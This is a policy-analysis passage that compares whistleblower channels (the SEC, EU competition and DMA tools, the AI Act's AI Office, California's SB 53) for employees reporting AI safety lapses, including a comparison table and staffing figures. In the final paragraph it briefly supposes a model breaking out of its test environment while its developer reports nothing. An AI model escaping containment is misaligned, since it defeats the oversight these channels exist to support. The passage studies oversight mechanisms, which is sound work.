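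An AI regulator could not copy the SEC's award scheme unchanged. Awards come out of financial sanctions, and when an engineer prevents a dangerous launch, there may be no violation to punish. Rewards also attract tips with thin evidence from people hoping for money, which would be a problem for an office with a few dozen specialists.

### The European Commission's quiet inboxes

The European Commission has run an anonymous tool for reporting breaches of competition law since 2017. It received "around 100 messages per year", according to a notice by the European Commission (2023). The Commission called this a steady stream and said the tool had helped it detect unlawful practices faster. But it gave only an average for the whole period, so the yearly number could have declined.

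A similar whistleblower tool for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms, opened on April 30, 2024. It received 20 submissions concerning seven companies by the end of that year, a rate of about 30 a year, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). The following year's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts the mergers that companies notified and the responses to a public consultation, but not the submissions to the tool. Nobody outside the Commission can therefore tell whether submissions rose or fell.

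Both totals are far smaller than the SEC's, but many people who write to the SEC are investors complaining about scams, and the European tools offer no reward. *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement* (Hinck and van den Boom, 2025) suggests further reasons why people might not use the Digital Markets Act tool. Many potential informants are businesses that depend on the platform they would report. They have few rights in the procedure beyond sending information, and it is unclear how well the law would protect them if the platform identified them. The platform could also retaliate in subtle ways that are hard to prove, such as changing a search ranking.

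Hinck and van den Boom also describe a dilemma for anonymous reporters. If they provide too little detail, the Commission can't verify the claim and won't open an investigation. If they provide too much, the details may reveal who they are. For example, naming the results folder could identify the engineer.

A regulator with strong powers can ease this dilemma. It could ask several companies for the results of every cyber test their policies require, instead of asking one company about one folder. The engineer's employer would have to produce the missing file or admit that it didn't exist, and the request wouldn't reveal that anyone had reported the problem. This works only if the regulator has the capacity to ask many questions whose answers it doesn't need.

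The Commission doesn't appear to have published a count for the AI Act tool. The tool covers only a few AI companies, much as the Digital Markets Act tool covers only a few large platforms, so a few dozen reports a year would be a reasonable guess. That may be too high for staff reports alone, because the Digital Markets Act tool also takes complaints from business users.

### Can the receiver judge a report and act on it?

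| Channel | Receiver | What the reporter gains | What the reporter hears | Can the receiver judge and act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Limited immunity, confidentiality | A dated receipt and published lessons | Judges, but leaves action to the FAA |
| NRC allegations | The regulator | Legal protection, an inspection | Written findings, if named | Both |
| NRC differing opinions | A panel of three | A technical review | A written decision, with appeal | Judges; senior officials act |
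| SEC | The regulator | Possible award, legal protection | Usually little until a case ends | Both, with fewer staff than before |
| EU competition and platform tools | The Commission | Anonymity | Questions through the tool | Both |
| EU AI Act tool | The AI Office | Anonymity, legal protection for some | Replies by set deadlines | Both, with a small team |
| California, under SB 53 | The Attorney General | Legal protection for covered employees | No promised reply | Acts on violations; technical capacity unclear |

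The AI Office has the powers it needs. The European Commission says the Office can evaluate models, demand information and impose sanctions. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that it can also interview company staff during investigations and, in serious cases, cut off a company's access to the EU market. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Neither account links these inquiries to reports from staff.

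The Office also has people who could understand the engineer's report. Shortly before enforcement began, it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Office's early recruits included researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. A cybersecurity specialist can judge much better than a compliance officer whether an old cyber test covers a new model.

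It is less certain whether there are enough of these people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit in late July, and the Commission announced 38 more for the Office a few days later. These numbers cover different groups and dates, so they can't simply be added. In September, AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) still gave 36 and reported that eight think tanks wanted 160 enforcement staff by 2030. Either the new recruits hadn't all started, or the article repeated an old number.

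The Office could easily read a few dozen reports a year, which is less than one a week. Pursuing them would compete with its other work, and Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office. Late replies could be an early sign of strain. The Office promises to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If reporters increasingly hear back only after six months, the Office has probably begun to neglect the channel.

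The California Attorney General's office has experience investigating companies and taking them to court, which suits a report that a developer skipped a test required by its published safety framework. A lawyer can compare the framework with the company's records without knowing how the model works. There appears to be no public account of how many of the office's staff could assess a disputed test, or of a technical team like the AI Office's.

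California also splits the information between two offices. Staff write to the Attorney General, while companies send incident reports and risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 allows the two offices to pass certain reports to other state agencies but doesn't require them to compare what they receive. If an engineer wrote that a model had broken out of its test environment and her company reported nothing, the contradiction would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but only someone who compared the two offices' records would notice it.
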